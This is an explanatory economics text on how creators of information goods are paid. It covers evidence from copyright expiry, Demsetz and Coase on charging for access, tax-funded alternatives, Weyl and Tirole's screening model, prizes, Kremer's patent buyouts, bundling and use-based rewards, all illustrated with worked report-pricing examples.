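In 2013, Britain extended copyright in sound recordings from 50 years to 70. Recordings from 1962 and earlier had already lost protection, but slightly newer ones kept it. Watson, MacGarvie and McKeon (2022), in *It Was 50 Years Ago Today*, studied artists who were popular in Britain in the 1960s and found that British re-releases of a song rose by 160 to 340 percent once its recording copyright expired, compared with songs of the same age still in copyright. Re-releases measure supply rather than listening, and one more compilation album with the same song on it may bring the song no new listeners.

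Artists, however, were less likely to perform songs in concert if the recording copyright had expired, presumably because they use concerts to promote recordings that pay them royalties. This is more direct evidence of the kind of investment that Liebowitz inferred from sales.

On the streaming service Spotify, copyright made no difference to whether popular songs were available. Spotify licenses very large catalogues at once, so the copyright status of one song hardly matters. Amazon sells downloads one song at a time, and there copyright expiry increased availability much as it did for physical releases. Exclusive rights seem to restrict supply less when one agreement covers many works.

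Studies of reuse in film and video are less consistent. *It was Fifty Years Ago Today* (MacGarvie, McKeon and Watson, 2018), an earlier draft of the music study, reviews several by Heald. One found that copyright had no effect on whether film-makers used old songs, but a later one found that they used out-of-copyright songs more. On YouTube, 77 percent of the copyrighted songs in his sample were available, compared with 70 percent of the uncopyrighted ones.

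YouTube's Content ID system makes it easier for copyright owners to permit use of their work. It automatically notifies them when a video contains their work, and they can either block the video or earn money from it. By 2021 owners had chosen to earn money in more than 90 percent of cases, according to Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament. Peukert concludes that licensed digital services increased consumption and reduced deadweight loss compared with the years when owners relied on lawsuits and blocking.

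Free access to a digital copy can help sell the paid version. Peukert cites a 2023 study in which Nagaraj and Reimers found that books digitised by Google could sell more printed copies afterwards. Sales rose more for less popular books, and readers also bought other works by the same authors that Google had not digitised.

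## What is the case for charging for access all the same?

Defenders of access charges rarely deny that a price above marginal cost excludes people who value access at more than it costs to serve them. They argue that other ways of paying creators also cause losses, and that people learn from prices what is worth producing, which they could not easily learn otherwise.

### Real markets and real governments

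Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to how Arrow concluded that a body outside the market should pay for research. He called Arrow's comparison of markets with an ideal the "nirvana approach" and thought economists should instead compare real markets with real governments.

According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic account from a Canadian free-market think tank, Demsetz accused Arrow of three fallacies. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, an economist finds a fault in the market and assumes that a government would do better. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants, dislikes the performance and gives the prize to the other.

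Demsetz's "free lunch" fallacy is the mistake of treating a cost as if people could avoid it for nothing. Arrow had argued that inventors bear too much risk because they can't buy enough protection against failure. Demsetz replied that if a market in such protection would cost more to run than people would gain from it, they lose nothing by doing without it. Similarly, nobody calls mining companies inefficient for leaving iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig out.

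The "people could be different" fallacy is blaming an institution for ordinary human behaviour. Insured people take less care, for example, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Demsetz wrote that efficiency must refer to "people as they are, not as they could be". He applied this to politicians too, who he thought had held back improvements to the American postal service because postal workers might lose their jobs and vote against them.

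Iron ore is a poor comparison for information because digging up ore uses labour and machinery, while emailing the groundwater report to fifty more residents uses almost nothing. The residents go without because the hydrologist has no cheap way to offer them a low price while still charging the drilling firms a high one. Demsetz could fairly call that a real cost, but it is a cost of relying on access charges, so it should count against them.

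Arrow's alternative also existed in practice, since universities and governments already financed most basic research. Demsetz's standard applies equally to his own side, because officials' mistakes do not prove that markets do better. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, a short biography by the economist David Henderson, notes that Demsetz conceded that ideal government intervention might improve matters. He objected that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

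### Payment as a test of value

Demsetz also asked how producers in Arrow's ideal economy, where users pay nothing, would know which research people wanted. When users pay, producers can tell from the prices what is worth producing.

Coase had made a similar argument in "The Marginal Cost Controversy" (1946), his reply to Hotelling's plan to pay fixed costs from taxes. A railway company that depends on fares has reason to forecast demand carefully, because it loses money if too few people travel. An official who can cover the shortfall from taxes has less reason to be careful, and nobody learns afterwards whether passengers would have paid the full cost of the line. Coase also objected that the subsidies would shift income to people who use the subsidised products. If a county tax paid for the groundwater report, a shopkeeper without a well would be paying for information that mainly helps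 farmers.

*Prices versus Prizes* (Spulber, 2014) extended the argument to inventions. The price of a patented invention can fall when a better substitute appears, or rise when someone invents a product that works with it, and inventors and investors can change their plans in response. Officials who offer a prize must decide in advance what they want and what it is worth. Spulber, an economist at Northwestern University, had research support from Qualcomm, which earns large sums by licensing patents.

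The market test rejects bad projects more reliably than it accepts good ones. If readers willingly pay a total of $2,000 for a report that cost $2,000, they must value it at least that much, so it passes the creation rule. But a report that cannot recover its cost may still be worth writing, like the $3,000 report in the thousand-reader example.

The test also becomes less reliable when works compete. Suppose 500 people would buy a report at $5, but a second author publishes a near copy at the same price and half of them buy that instead. The second author earns $1,250, although readers gain almost nothing from the copy. Revenue measures what buyers pay for the work they choose, which can be much more than the value that work adds to what was already available.

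Where it was practical, Coase preferred a two-part charge, with customers paying a fixed amount for the cost of connecting them and then the marginal cost of each unit. The equivalent for information is a subscription with unlimited reading, which removes the loss from charging for repeat visits. But for simplicity, Coase's example assumed that each fixed cost belonged to a particular customer. All the readers of a report share its fixed cost, so there is no natural way to divide it. A subscription of $2.76 would turn away the same 276 readers as a price of $2.76.

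### What a dollar of tax costs

Taxes discourage some worthwhile work and purchases, so raising one more dollar destroys some value, a loss economists call the marginal excess burden. Under Dupuit's square rule, the total waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so adding to an existing tax does much more harm than introducing a small one. Raising a tax from 30 to 31 percent adds about 61 times as much waste as introducing it at 1 percent, because 31² − 30² = 61.

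Estimates vary widely. Soon after the 2010 Affordable Care Act, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the burden of American federal taxes at 14 to 52 cents per dollar, depending on the tax, with an average of about 44 cents. Americans for Prosperity's *The High Costs of the Existing Federal Tax System* gives a range from about 20 cents to over a dollar, with about 40 cents as typical. Both organisations favour lower taxes. Spulber relies on a much higher figure, $2 per dollar, from the economist Martin Feldstein's 1999 study of income tax. That estimate assumes that people report much less income when tax rates rise, but later research has mostly found smaller responses.

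The cost also depends on which tax the government uses. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (Johansson and Kriström, 2025) distinguishes taxes that change people's behaviour from lump-sum taxes, which people owe whatever they do. A tax on greenhouse gas emissions also changes behaviour, but is meant to reduce a harm. Hotelling wanted to tax the site value of land partly because landowners cannot respond by producing less land.

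Some economists doubt that governments should add this cost to the price of a project at all. Bas Jacobs argued in a 2018 article that an extra dollar of revenue costs society exactly one dollar if the government has set its taxes as well as possible. Taxes that fall mainly on richer people make incomes more equal, and under the best tax system this gain offsets the waste.

### Taxes against prices

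Spulber argues that advocates of prizes count the waste from prices but ignore the waste from taxes. Suppose the government paid for a $2,000 report with a tax of $2.76 on each copy. The same 276 readers would go without the report, and the same $382 of value would be lost. Critics usually reply that no government would choose such a tax. Spulber quotes the economist Michael Kremer, who observed that monopoly prices on a patented good can be equivalent to a tax of several thousand percent. A government that spread the same burden over many goods would normally waste less.

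Spulber also points out that the government has to raise the whole reward, which is usually much larger than the loss it wants to prevent. In this example it would have to collect $2,000 to prevent a $382 loss, so taxes are better than the break-even price only if they waste less than about 19 cents per dollar raised. At 30 cents, funding free access through taxes wastes $600, so charging $2.76 is better.

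If the seller instead charges the most profitable price, $5, the waste is $1,250, and taxes are better as long as they waste less than about 62 cents per dollar. So it matters whether competition keeps prices near the break-even level. Spulber believes competition usually limits prices, since the United States has more than two million active patents, many covering rival technologies. This is plausible for inventions with close substitutes, but less so for a work that nothing else can replace.

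A government can also combine the two sources of money. Let λ be the waste per tax dollar, and let taxes pay whatever part of the cost F readers do not pay. The total waste at a price of p dollars is

50p² + λ × (F − revenue)

where revenue is p × (1,000 − 100p). The total is lowest when

p = 10λ/(1 + 2λ)

unless this price would raise more than the report costs, in which case the break-even price is enough. At 30 cents per tax dollar, the best price is about $1.88. Readers then pay $1,523 and taxes supply $477. The price wastes $176 and the taxes waste $143, a total of $319. This is less than the waste from either source alone.

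| Waste per tax dollar | Waste on the $2,000 report, taxes only | Waste on the $2,000 report, best combination | Net value of the $3,000 report, taxes only | Net value of the $3,000 report, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.14 | $280 | $203 | $1,580 | $1,657 |
| $0.30 | $600 | $319 | $1,100 | $1,381 |
| $0.44 | $880 | $365 | $680 | $1,195 |
| $1.00 | $2,000 | $382 | −$1,000 | $667 |
| $2.00 | $4,000 | $382 | −$4,000 | $0 |

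A subsidy saves very little on the $2,000 report once taxes waste 44 cents per dollar. It matters far more for the $3,000 report, whose cost no single price can cover. Paying for that report entirely through taxes still produces a net gain of $1,100 when the waste is 30 cents per dollar, and a partial subsidy is worthwhile until the waste reaches Feldstein's $2. The calculation assumes that the government knows how much readers value the report and can hold the seller to the chosen price.

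### Costs that continue after creation

Spulber disputes the assumption that the marginal cost of using an invention is zero. A factory may need the inventor's help to use a new process, and somebody has to find the factory, explain the process and negotiate terms. If anyone could use the invention for free, perhaps no one would pay for this work. Liebowitz explained the higher sales of copyrighted novels in a similar way.

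The argument is stronger for a manufacturing process than for a report that readers can find and understand on their own. Even for a process, an engineer can charge for advice without charging for the right to use the invention. But advertising is harder to pay for separately, because a firm that advertises a freely available work also helps its rivals.

Running a prize system would cost money too. The US patent office spends about $2.5 billion a year and grants more than 250,000 patents. Spulber thinks officials would need many times that budget to judge so many inventions themselves. He also expects inventors to spend time lobbying for prizes and politicians to favour their allies.

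Arrow had mentioned the Soviet Union as an example of separating rewards from charges. The state owned inventions and gave inventors certificates and modest payments that depended on use. Spulber calls the results poor. But Soviet factories differed from American ones in many other ways, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the reward system. Spulber objects only to replacing patents with government prizes, and accepts that prizes can be useful alongside patents.

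### Prices as a filter

Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, give a reason to charge for access that would hold even if taxation caused no waste. In their model, a government wants to reward useful inventions but cannot see what they are worth. Each inventor knows the fixed cost, how many people would use the invention if it were free, and how much those people would pay. The government can observe only the price and the number of copies sold.

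Suppose one author could write the original 1,000-reader report and another could write a digest of information already available elsewhere, each at a cost of $2,000. More people would read the digest if it were free, but nobody values it at more than $1.

| | Original report | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Readers if free | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Values, spread evenly | $0 to $10 | $0 to $1 |
| Total value if free | $5,000 | $1,500 |
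| Most that a single price can raise | $2,500 | $750 |

A government that made both works free would have to pay authors $2 per download to get the original written. The digest's author would then receive $6,000 for a work that costs $500 more than it is worth. If authors charge readers instead, only the original can cover its cost. The digest has more readers at any price below about 69 cents, and the original has more above that. A government that only counts downloads of free works therefore cannot see the difference in value.

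Weyl and Tirole give the real example of the Netscape Navigator web browser in the 1990s. Many people used it, but it sold cheaply because it offered little that its rivals lacked. America Online had fewer customers, but they paid much more.

Charging filters out bad digests, but if the author of the original charges $5, readers lose $1,250 of its value and the net gain falls from $3,000 to $1,750. That loss is larger than the $500 overpaid for one bad digest, so charging is the better choice only if free access with payment per download would attract three or more such digests.

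### Why full monopoly is never best

Weyl and Tirole looked for a compromise between paying per download and letting sellers charge whatever they like. The government calculates a score from the price p and the number of buyers q, and pays a higher reward for a higher score:

score = q^(1 − α) × p^α

The number α, between 0 and ½, sets how much the price counts in a seller's score. When α is 0, only the number of buyers matters, so sellers give their work away. When α is ½, the score depends only on revenue, so they charge the monopoly price. Between the two, they charge less than that because each lost buyer lowers their score more. If buyers' values are spread evenly, a seller's best price is 2α times the monopoly price.

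If α = 0.35, the original's author would charge $3.50 and have 650 buyers, for a score of about 104. The digest's author would charge 35 cents and have 1,950 buyers, for a score of about 95, the highest the digest can get at any price. Because the original scores higher, the government can pay at least $2,000 for it and too little for the digest to make the digest worthwhile. Charging $3.50 wastes about $613, roughly half the waste at $5.

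Full monopoly is never the best choice in this model. Near the monopoly price, the score already ranks works almost perfectly by value, so raising the price further barely improves the selection. But it still turns away readers of every work, including works that authors would have written anyway. Cutting the original's price from $5 to $4.90 recovers about $50 of value.

Near a price of zero, the balance is reversed. A 10-cent charge wastes only about 50 cents on the original and begins to separate works that people value highly from works they barely want. Some charge is therefore better than none, provided that giving every inventor the same fixed prize, whatever they produced, would do more harm than good.

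How high the charge should be depends on two things about the supply of works:

- Elasticity is how strongly the number of works responds to the reward. If most authors would write anyway, a high price harms many readers and improves the selection very little.
- Inequality is how much works with the same revenue differ in price and audience. One report might earn $2,500 from 500 readers at $5, and another from 50,000 readers at 5 cents. If all works had a similar value per reader, counting readers would be enough.

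Weyl and Tirole multiply elasticity by inequality, which they measure as the variance of the logarithm of p/q, and average the result over works, giving more weight to high earners. If V is this average, their formula for large V becomes, when values spread evenly,

α ≈ ½ − 1/(3V)

If V is 10, for example, α is about 0.47 and the seller should charge about 93 percent of the monopoly price.

This may explain why some markets rely more on prices than others. Clinical trials give officials a fairly good idea of how much a medicine helps each patient, so governments have less need of a market price to judge its value. But nobody may know what a new computer program is worth until people buy it. Online music shops kept song prices low and similar, and any one shop supplied only a small part of a song's income, so its prices had little effect on which songs musicians recorded. Apple let app developers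 set their own prices. Weyl and Tirole cite a study by William Weingarten, who estimated from App Store data that the best α for apps was about 0.44, which would mean charging slightly less than the monopoly price. Weyl and Tirole had support from Nokia, and Tirole's institute had support from Microsoft.

The model assumes that works neither compete with nor build on each other. But a news article that only repeats a rival's scoop can earn money without adding much, and a high price for research data can prevent later discoveries whose value isn't reflected in what any buyer pays. Weyl and Tirole left imitation and cumulative innovation for later work. The filter also ranks works by what people can pay, so it can reject a report that is valuable mainly to poor farmers.

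The filter also doesn't require every reader to pay for as long as the work exists. Weyl and Tirole mention that the price could vary over time, by region or at random to learn more about demand. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that for some special kinds of demand, sellers still needed to charge a high enough price often enough for this to work. A government might therefore let an author charge for a few months or in a few places, estimate what the work is worth, and pay to make it free for everyone else.

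## How can creation be paid for when access is free?

If readers do not pay for access, somebody else has to cover the fixed cost. Funders can pay for the work in advance through grants and salaries, or offer a prize for a finished result. A government can buy a patent and let everybody use the invention. A seller can charge a flat fee for a large collection, so that each further item costs the subscriber nothing. A government can also put a levy on a related product, such as televisions, and use the proceeds to pay creators.

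| Arrangement | Who pays the fixed cost? | Who decides what to make? | Who still goes without? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and salaries | Taxpayers, universities or donors, even if the work fails | The funder, choosing among researchers' proposals | Nobody, if the researcher publishes the results |
| Prizes | The inventor at first, then the sponsor if the inventor succeeds | The sponsor, who sets the goal | Nobody, if the winner gives up exclusive rights |
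| Patent buyouts | The inventor at first, then taxpayers | Inventors, guided by what they expect companies to bid | People who cannot afford the few inventions that stay under patent |
| Subscriptions and bundles | Subscribers | The company that assembles the bundle | People who value the whole bundle at less than its price |
| Levies | Buyers of the taxed product | Whoever sets the rules for the fund | People who give up the product because of the levy |

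### Grants and prizes

If the water authority pays the hydrologist $6,000 in advance, everyone in the valley can read the report for free, but the authority pays even if the report is poor. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, pointed out that a funder who pays for effort instead of results has trouble telling whether researchers are working hard and whether their questions are of purely scientific interest. He cited an estimate that government-funded research brought society no measurable return, but called it extreme and noted that other economists disagreed.

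A prize pays only for results, so the inventor bears the risk of failure. But, as Spulber objected, the sponsor must decide in advance what it wants. In the 1990s the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, take less than 20 minutes and cost under 25 cents to make. Kremer objected that a slightly less accurate test that was much cheaper and faster would win nothing, even if it did more good.

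A sponsor could avoid this by setting the reward after seeing the invention. But by then the inventor has already paid to develop it, and the sponsor is tempted to pay too little. Kremer's example is the £20,000 that Britain offered for a way to find longitude at sea. The inventor of the marine chronometer had great difficulty collecting it, though some historians are more sympathetic to the officials.

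The choice therefore depends largely on what the funder knows. *Prizes vs Patents*, a review on the website Progress.org, credits the economist Brian Wright with the first formal treatment of this point, in 1983. To set a prize, the funder needs to know what the invention is worth, and to write a research contract, it needs to know what the work should cost. Patents require neither piece of information, so they are more attractive when the funder knows little. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in a passage from *Intellectual Property* quoted by SSTI, an American non-profit organisation, similarly concluded that patents and copyrights are not the best system when everybody can observe both costs and values.

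Vaccines suit prizes because health officials can estimate in advance how much illness a vaccine would prevent. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poorer countries. Participating companies agreed to charge at most $3.50 a dose, which kept the vaccine affordable. They also received a share of the pledge, which gave them a reason to build factories.

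According to a 2020 review by Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, more than 150 million children received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage caught up with the world average about five years faster than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such pledge. But the economists wrote that nobody knows what would have happened without the programme. The vaccines were already in late-stage development, so the programme is better evidence that a reward can speed up production and delivery than that it can lead to a new invention.

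### Buying a patent and giving it away

Louis Daguerre invented an early form of photography in 1837. He offered to sell instructions to one buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but neither offer succeeded. In July 1839 the French government bought his patent in return for pensions of 6,000 francs a year to Daguerre and 4,000 to his partner, with half as much for their widows. It then let anyone use the process except in England, where Daguerre's patent stayed in force.

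Within months, his manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and chemistry. Kremer thought free access had plausibly helped, but acknowledged that nobody can know how photography would have spread without it. Free access may also have favoured the wrong technology. William Fox Talbot charged high fees for a rival process that made prints from negatives, and photographers abandoned it. Twenty years later they adopted a new process that also used negatives.

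The French price came from politicians. Kremer proposed using an auction to set it:

1. An inventor who already holds a patent asks the government to auction it, and pays the cost of running the auction.
2. Companies submit sealed bids for the exclusive right to the invention. The highest bidder would pay only the second-highest bid, so companies have little reason to bid less than they think the patent is worth.
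3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, meaning the profit an owner could make from it. It offers the inventor this amount multiplied by a markup of at least two.
4. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government holds a lottery. Usually, perhaps nine times out of ten, it lets everybody use the invention. Otherwise it sells the patent to the highest bidder.

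The lottery gives companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government never sold a patent, companies could bid any amount without risk. With the lottery, a company that bids too much may have to buy the patent for more than it is worth, yet most inventions still become free to use.

The markup is needed because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. Kremer concluded from earlier studies that society's return on research was at least twice the inventor's, even at monopoly prices. Free use would raise this to about 2.5 times. He also guessed that companies spent a quarter of their research money duplicating existing products, which raised the figure for original research to about 3.3 times. He used two as a cautious estimate.

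In the thousand-reader example, a markup of two happens to be exactly right. A monopolist could earn $2,500 from the original report, so its author would receive $5,000, the report's full value. The digest's author would receive $1,500, less than the $2,000 it costs to write, and so would not write it. A monopoly price would also deter the digest, but the buyout lets nearly everybody read the original free. The buyout would also cover the cost of the $3,000 version of the report.

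The drawback is that the government pays what a work is worth, which may be far more than it cost to produce. If taxes waste 30 cents per dollar raised, raising $5,000 wastes $1,500. Charging $5 for the original wastes only $1,250, so buying out a report that costs $2,000 to write, and that the author would have written anyway, does more harm than good. Buying out the report that costs $3,000 would still bring a net gain of $500.

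A smaller markup would cost the government less, but inventors might refuse the offer. Suppose an inventor knows what a patent is worth, while bidders know only that it is worth between $50 million and $150 million. Without a markup, the inventor would accept only offers above the true value. Bidders would realise that any patent they could win was probably worth less than their bid, and would offer no more than $50 million. With a markup of two, they can safely bid the average of $100 million. The government then offers $200 million, which every inventor would accept.

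### How a buyout can go wrong

Kremer considered bribery perhaps the main weakness of his plan. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and the government sells one patent in ten. If the inventor persuades companies to bid $110 million, the government's offer rises by $20 million. The winning company overpays by $10 million, but only one time in ten, so it loses $1 million on average. The inventor can easily cover that loss with a bribe.

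Kremer suggested basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe several companies to raise it. The government could also cap its offer at a multiple of past sales, although inventors might then inflate their sales with discounts. In *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, Galasso, Mitchell and Virag studied buyouts priced using market results and took such manipulation into account.

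Patents that are worth more together cause a different problem. Suppose two patents would earn $10 million each alone but $100 million together. If the government buys them separately, bidders for each one expect the other to be free, which makes each patent worth $90 million to them. With a markup of two, the government pays $360 million for a pair worth only $200 million to society. It overpays because both prices include the extra value the patents have in combination. Kremer therefore recommended buying such patents as a set.

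A government may also break its promise. Eli Whitney sold the South Carolina rights to his cotton gin to the state for $50,000 in 1802. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover its earlier payments and had him arrested, though the legislature reversed this in 1804. Kremer concluded from the Whitney case that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to overpay for useless inventions. Two nineteenth-century examples are weak evidence for this, but his plan protects inventors by letting them refuse an offer. Shavell and van Ypersele (1999), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, also found that letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent would be better than patents alone.

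Kremer thought medicines were the best place to start. Bidders can learn a lot about a drug from its clinical trials, one patent often covers the whole product, and many companies can make it. Few of these conditions hold for a report on one valley's groundwater, which would probably attract too few bidders for an auction to work.

A government can also pay a yearly fee without buying the patent. England's National Health Service has tested this for new antibiotics. Each use of an antibiotic helps bacteria become resistant to it, so doctors hold new ones in reserve and companies sell very little. Paying per dose would reward companies for sales that increase resistance. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes paying a company a fixed annual fee, based mainly on the drug's value to the health service, however much doctors prescribe. The Pharmaceutical Journal's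 *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m per year* (2024) reported that contracts in an expanded scheme would be worth £5 million to £20 million a year each. A panel was still assessing the products in June 2026, according to a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Hodgson, *Antimicrobials*, 2026).

### Selling many works for one price

Private sellers can also charge nothing for each additional work by selling a bundle, a collection of works for a single price. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) showed in *Bundling Information Goods* that very large bundles can greatly reduce the loss from charging for access.

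Suppose each reader's value for a report is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and is independent of their value for any other report. As before, a report sold on its own earns the most at a price of $5, at which half the readers buy it.

Now suppose the seller offers two reports together at a price P of up to $10. We can draw every possible pair of values as a point in a square 10 units wide and 10 units high. The readers who don't buy are those whose two values add up to less than P. They fill a triangle in one corner with an area of P²/2. Since the square has an area of 100:

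share who buy = 1 − P²/200

revenue per reader = P × (1 − P²/200)

Revenue is highest when 1 − 3P²/200 = 0, so P = √(200/3), or about $8.16. At that price, two-thirds of readers buy the pair and the seller earns $5.44 per reader, compared with $5 from selling the reports separately.

The effect grows with the number of reports. The table gives approximate results per potential reader, at or near the most profitable prices.

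| Reports in the bundle | Price | Share of readers who buy | Revenue per report | Value readers keep per report | Value lost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $8.16 | 67% | $2.72 | $1.37 | $0.91 |
| 10 | $39.40 | 88% | $3.46 | $1.12 | $0.43 |
| 100 | $450 | 96% | $4.31 | $0.50 | $0.18 |

Selling a hundred reports as a $450 bundle earns the seller about $431 per reader, compared with $250 from selling them separately. Bundling earns more because each reader's high and low values average out. A report may be worth $1 to one reader and $9 to another, but nearly everybody values the hundred together at close to $500. The seller can therefore set one price just below what most people would pay, without knowing what anybody thinks of a particular report.

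Much of the gain from bundling goes to the seller. Readers keep slightly more value with a bundle of two than with separate sale, but with a bundle of a hundred each reader keeps only $50, compared with $125 under separate sale. Bakos and Brynjolfsson showed that as the bundle grows, the loss per item and the value readers keep per item both shrink towards zero.

The result depends on copies costing almost nothing. If serving each item is expensive, a bundle wastes money by supplying things that the buyer doesn't want.

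### When tastes go together

Averaging works poorly when a person who likes one item tends to like the others too. In the extreme case, each reader values all hundred reports equally. The bundle is then worth anything from $0 to $1,000, depending on the reader. The best price for the seller is $500, and half the readers go without, just as they would if the reports were sold separately.

In *Music for a Song*, Shiller and Waldfogel (2009) tested how far this limits bundling in practice. They asked 463 students at the Wharton business school in 2008, and 433 in 2009, for the most they would pay for each of 50 songs. Students who valued one song highly tended to value others highly too, with an average correlation of 0.37 in 2008 and 0.25 in 2009. They then calculated how the value of the songs would divide up at the most profitable prices.

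| Year and method of sale | Seller's revenue | Value buyers keep | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, one price for every song | 27.0% | 44.2% | 28.8% |
| 2008, all 50 songs as a bundle | 31.5% | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| 2009, one price for every song | 28.4% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| 2009, all 50 songs as a bundle | 36.5% | 40.3% | 23.2% |

Bundling raised revenue by 17 percent in 2008 and 29 percent in 2009, but the seller still captured little more than a third of the total value. The lost value rose slightly in 2008 and fell in 2009. More than half of the revenue gain came from bundles of only five songs, so adding thousands more would probably not have solved the problem. These figures are based on students' answers to a survey, but the students were much more likely to own the songs they said were worth at least 99 cents.

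A seller can sometimes deal with correlated tastes by charging groups different prices. Bakos and Brynjolfsson cite a company that sold the same antivirus bundle to home and business users at different prices. A seller who cannot tell the groups apart can offer a cheaper bundle with delayed stock prices, which home users may accept but traders will not. The delay adds back some waste, because it makes the product worse without saving money.

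### People who want one item

A farmer who wants only one report from a bundle of 100 will not pay $450 for the bundle, even if that report is worth hundreds of dollars to him. Sellers can offer single items alongside the bundle. Shiller and Waldfogel found that the most profitable combination in 2009 was $37.30 for all 50 songs and $7.50 for one, compared with $1.46 per song when the seller offered no bundle. The high single price pushes people towards the bundle. Keeping single songs at $1.46 would have cut the gain in revenue from 29 percent to 14.5 percent.

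Small bundles may also do worse than separate sale. *An Empirical Analysis of Digital Music Bundling Strategies* (2014) found that selling songs individually worked better than selling only whole albums. Offering songs at several prices, along with cheaper albums, raised record companies' revenue by 18 percent over uniform song prices, and buyers gained too. An item that a few people want very badly can also earn more outside a bundle, and cable television companies often sell boxing matches this way.

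### The power of the bundler

Large bundles can also weaken competition. In the example above, a report earns an average of $4.31 in a bundle of a hundred and $3.46 in a bundle of ten. *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) concludes that larger bundlers can outbid smaller ones for new works. They can also drive out a single-product company by adding a similar product to the bundle. Subscribers already have the bundler's version, so they will pay the rival only for the ways in which its product is better. A rival with lower costs or higher quality may therefore never enter the market. Single-product companies then have less reason to create new kinds of work, although bundlers may have more.

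Forcing companies to break up their bundles may not help consumers much. Crawford and Yurukoglu (2011), in *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets*, simulated a rule requiring American cable companies to sell each channel separately. If cable companies kept paying channel owners the same fees, consumers would be 19.2 percent better off. But a channel sold alone would appeal mainly to people willing to pay a lot for it, so its owner could demand a higher fee. In the simulation, fees rose by 103 percent, leaving consumers between 5.4 percent worse off and 0.2 percent better off. Crawford and Yurukoglu assumed that the channels themselves would not change, so their results do not cover effects on new programmes.

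### Levies

After South Carolina's bad faith, Whitney made a different deal with North Carolina and Tennessee. The two states taxed cotton gins and gave him the proceeds, so the machines' owners paid for the invention and the states didn't have to find the money elsewhere. Britain similarly funds public television by charging households to use television sets. A household that has paid can watch more programmes at no extra charge.

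A levy works best on a product that people value much more than the amount of the levy. Suppose 1,000 households would each get some benefit from a tablet computer beyond what it costs, with these benefits spread evenly from $0 to $100 and including anything they read on it free. A levy of t dollars turns away 10t households, so:

money raised = t × (1,000 − 10t)

lost value = 10t × t/2 = 5t²

A levy of about $2.04 raises $2,000. It leads about 20 households to give up the tablet, a loss of about $21. Raising the same amount by charging for the report turned away 276 readers and wasted $382.

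The comparison makes the levy look better than it is. It assumes that shops sell tablets at cost, but if they already charge more, each sale lost to the levy wastes more. It also leaves out Coase's objection that people who never use the report help to pay for it. A levy on a device that few readers own would raise little, and readers who use other devices would pay nothing.

A levy also doesn't measure which works people valued, and neither does a subscription. *The challenge of revenue sharing with bundled pricing*, which uses survey data about songs, points out that a seller cannot easily tell how much each song contributed to a bundle's revenue. The fund or seller therefore needs a rule for dividing the money among creators, and the obvious one is to base each share on how often people use the work.

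## Should creators be paid by how often their work is used?

Several European countries came close to abolishing patents in the nineteenth century, and the Netherlands did so in 1869. Many critics of patents wanted governments to pay inventors rewards and let everybody use the inventions. The philosopher John Stuart Mill preferred patents because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion" and pays more for more useful inventions. Paying creators from a fund according to use is an attempt to keep both advantages of patents without charging users.

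### Rewards that depend on sales

*Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) compares patents with government rewards. In its model, an innovator knows the demand for a product before investing in research, while the government knows only how likely each level of demand is. A patent prices out some buyers. It also gives the innovator too little incentive to do research, because monopoly profits are lower than the product's value to society.

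When the government pays a reward, anyone may copy the product, so competition brings its price down to marginal cost. But the government must offer the same reward for all products it cannot tell apart, and the best it can do is pay their average value. That is too little for the most valuable products and too much for the least valuable. Wright found in 1983 that the better system depends on how much the government knows.

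Shavell and van Ypersele then let the innovator choose between a reward and a patent. Suppose one author can write the 1,000-reader report, which earns up to $2,500 from sales. Another can write a leaflet that 1,000 readers value at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2, which earns up to $500 at a price of $1. The government cannot tell which is which, so it offers either author $510 to give up the copyright. The report's author refuses and sells the report as before. The leaflet's author accepts and has almost the same incentive to write as before, but the 500 readers who would not have paid $1 can now read the leaflet for free, a total gain of $250.

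The same reasoning applies to any mix of innovators. In the model, the optional system always beats patents alone, because a reward slightly above the lowest monopoly profit attracts only the innovators who would have earned least.

The model leaves out the cost of raising the money, and Shavell and van Ypersele concede that this weakens their case. If taxes waste 30 cents per dollar, raising $510 wastes $153 and the net gain from the leaflet falls to $97. If they waste more than about 49 cents per dollar, the offer does more harm than good. An optional reward can also be worse than a compulsory one, because innovators with the most profitable products will keep their patents and charge high prices.

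The government can set better rewards by waiting to see how much a product sells. The best reward for a given number of sales is the average value of all products that sell that many. Suppose reports and leaflets are equally common and each has 1,000 readers when free, but a report is worth $5,000 and a leaflet $1,000. The government should then pay $3,000 for 1,000 readers, which is too little for the report and three times what the leaflet is worth.

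Innovators lack information too, because they must decide how much to spend on research before they know how well a product will sell. The government can pay after seeing the sales. Shavell and van Ypersele conclude that if the government can learn as much from sales as the innovator knew at the start, rewards are better than patents even when innovators cannot choose between them.

Free use also helps later inventors. James Watt refused to let Jonathan Hornblower and Richard Trevithick improve his steam engine, so they had to wait until his patent expired in 1800 to develop their high-pressure engine.

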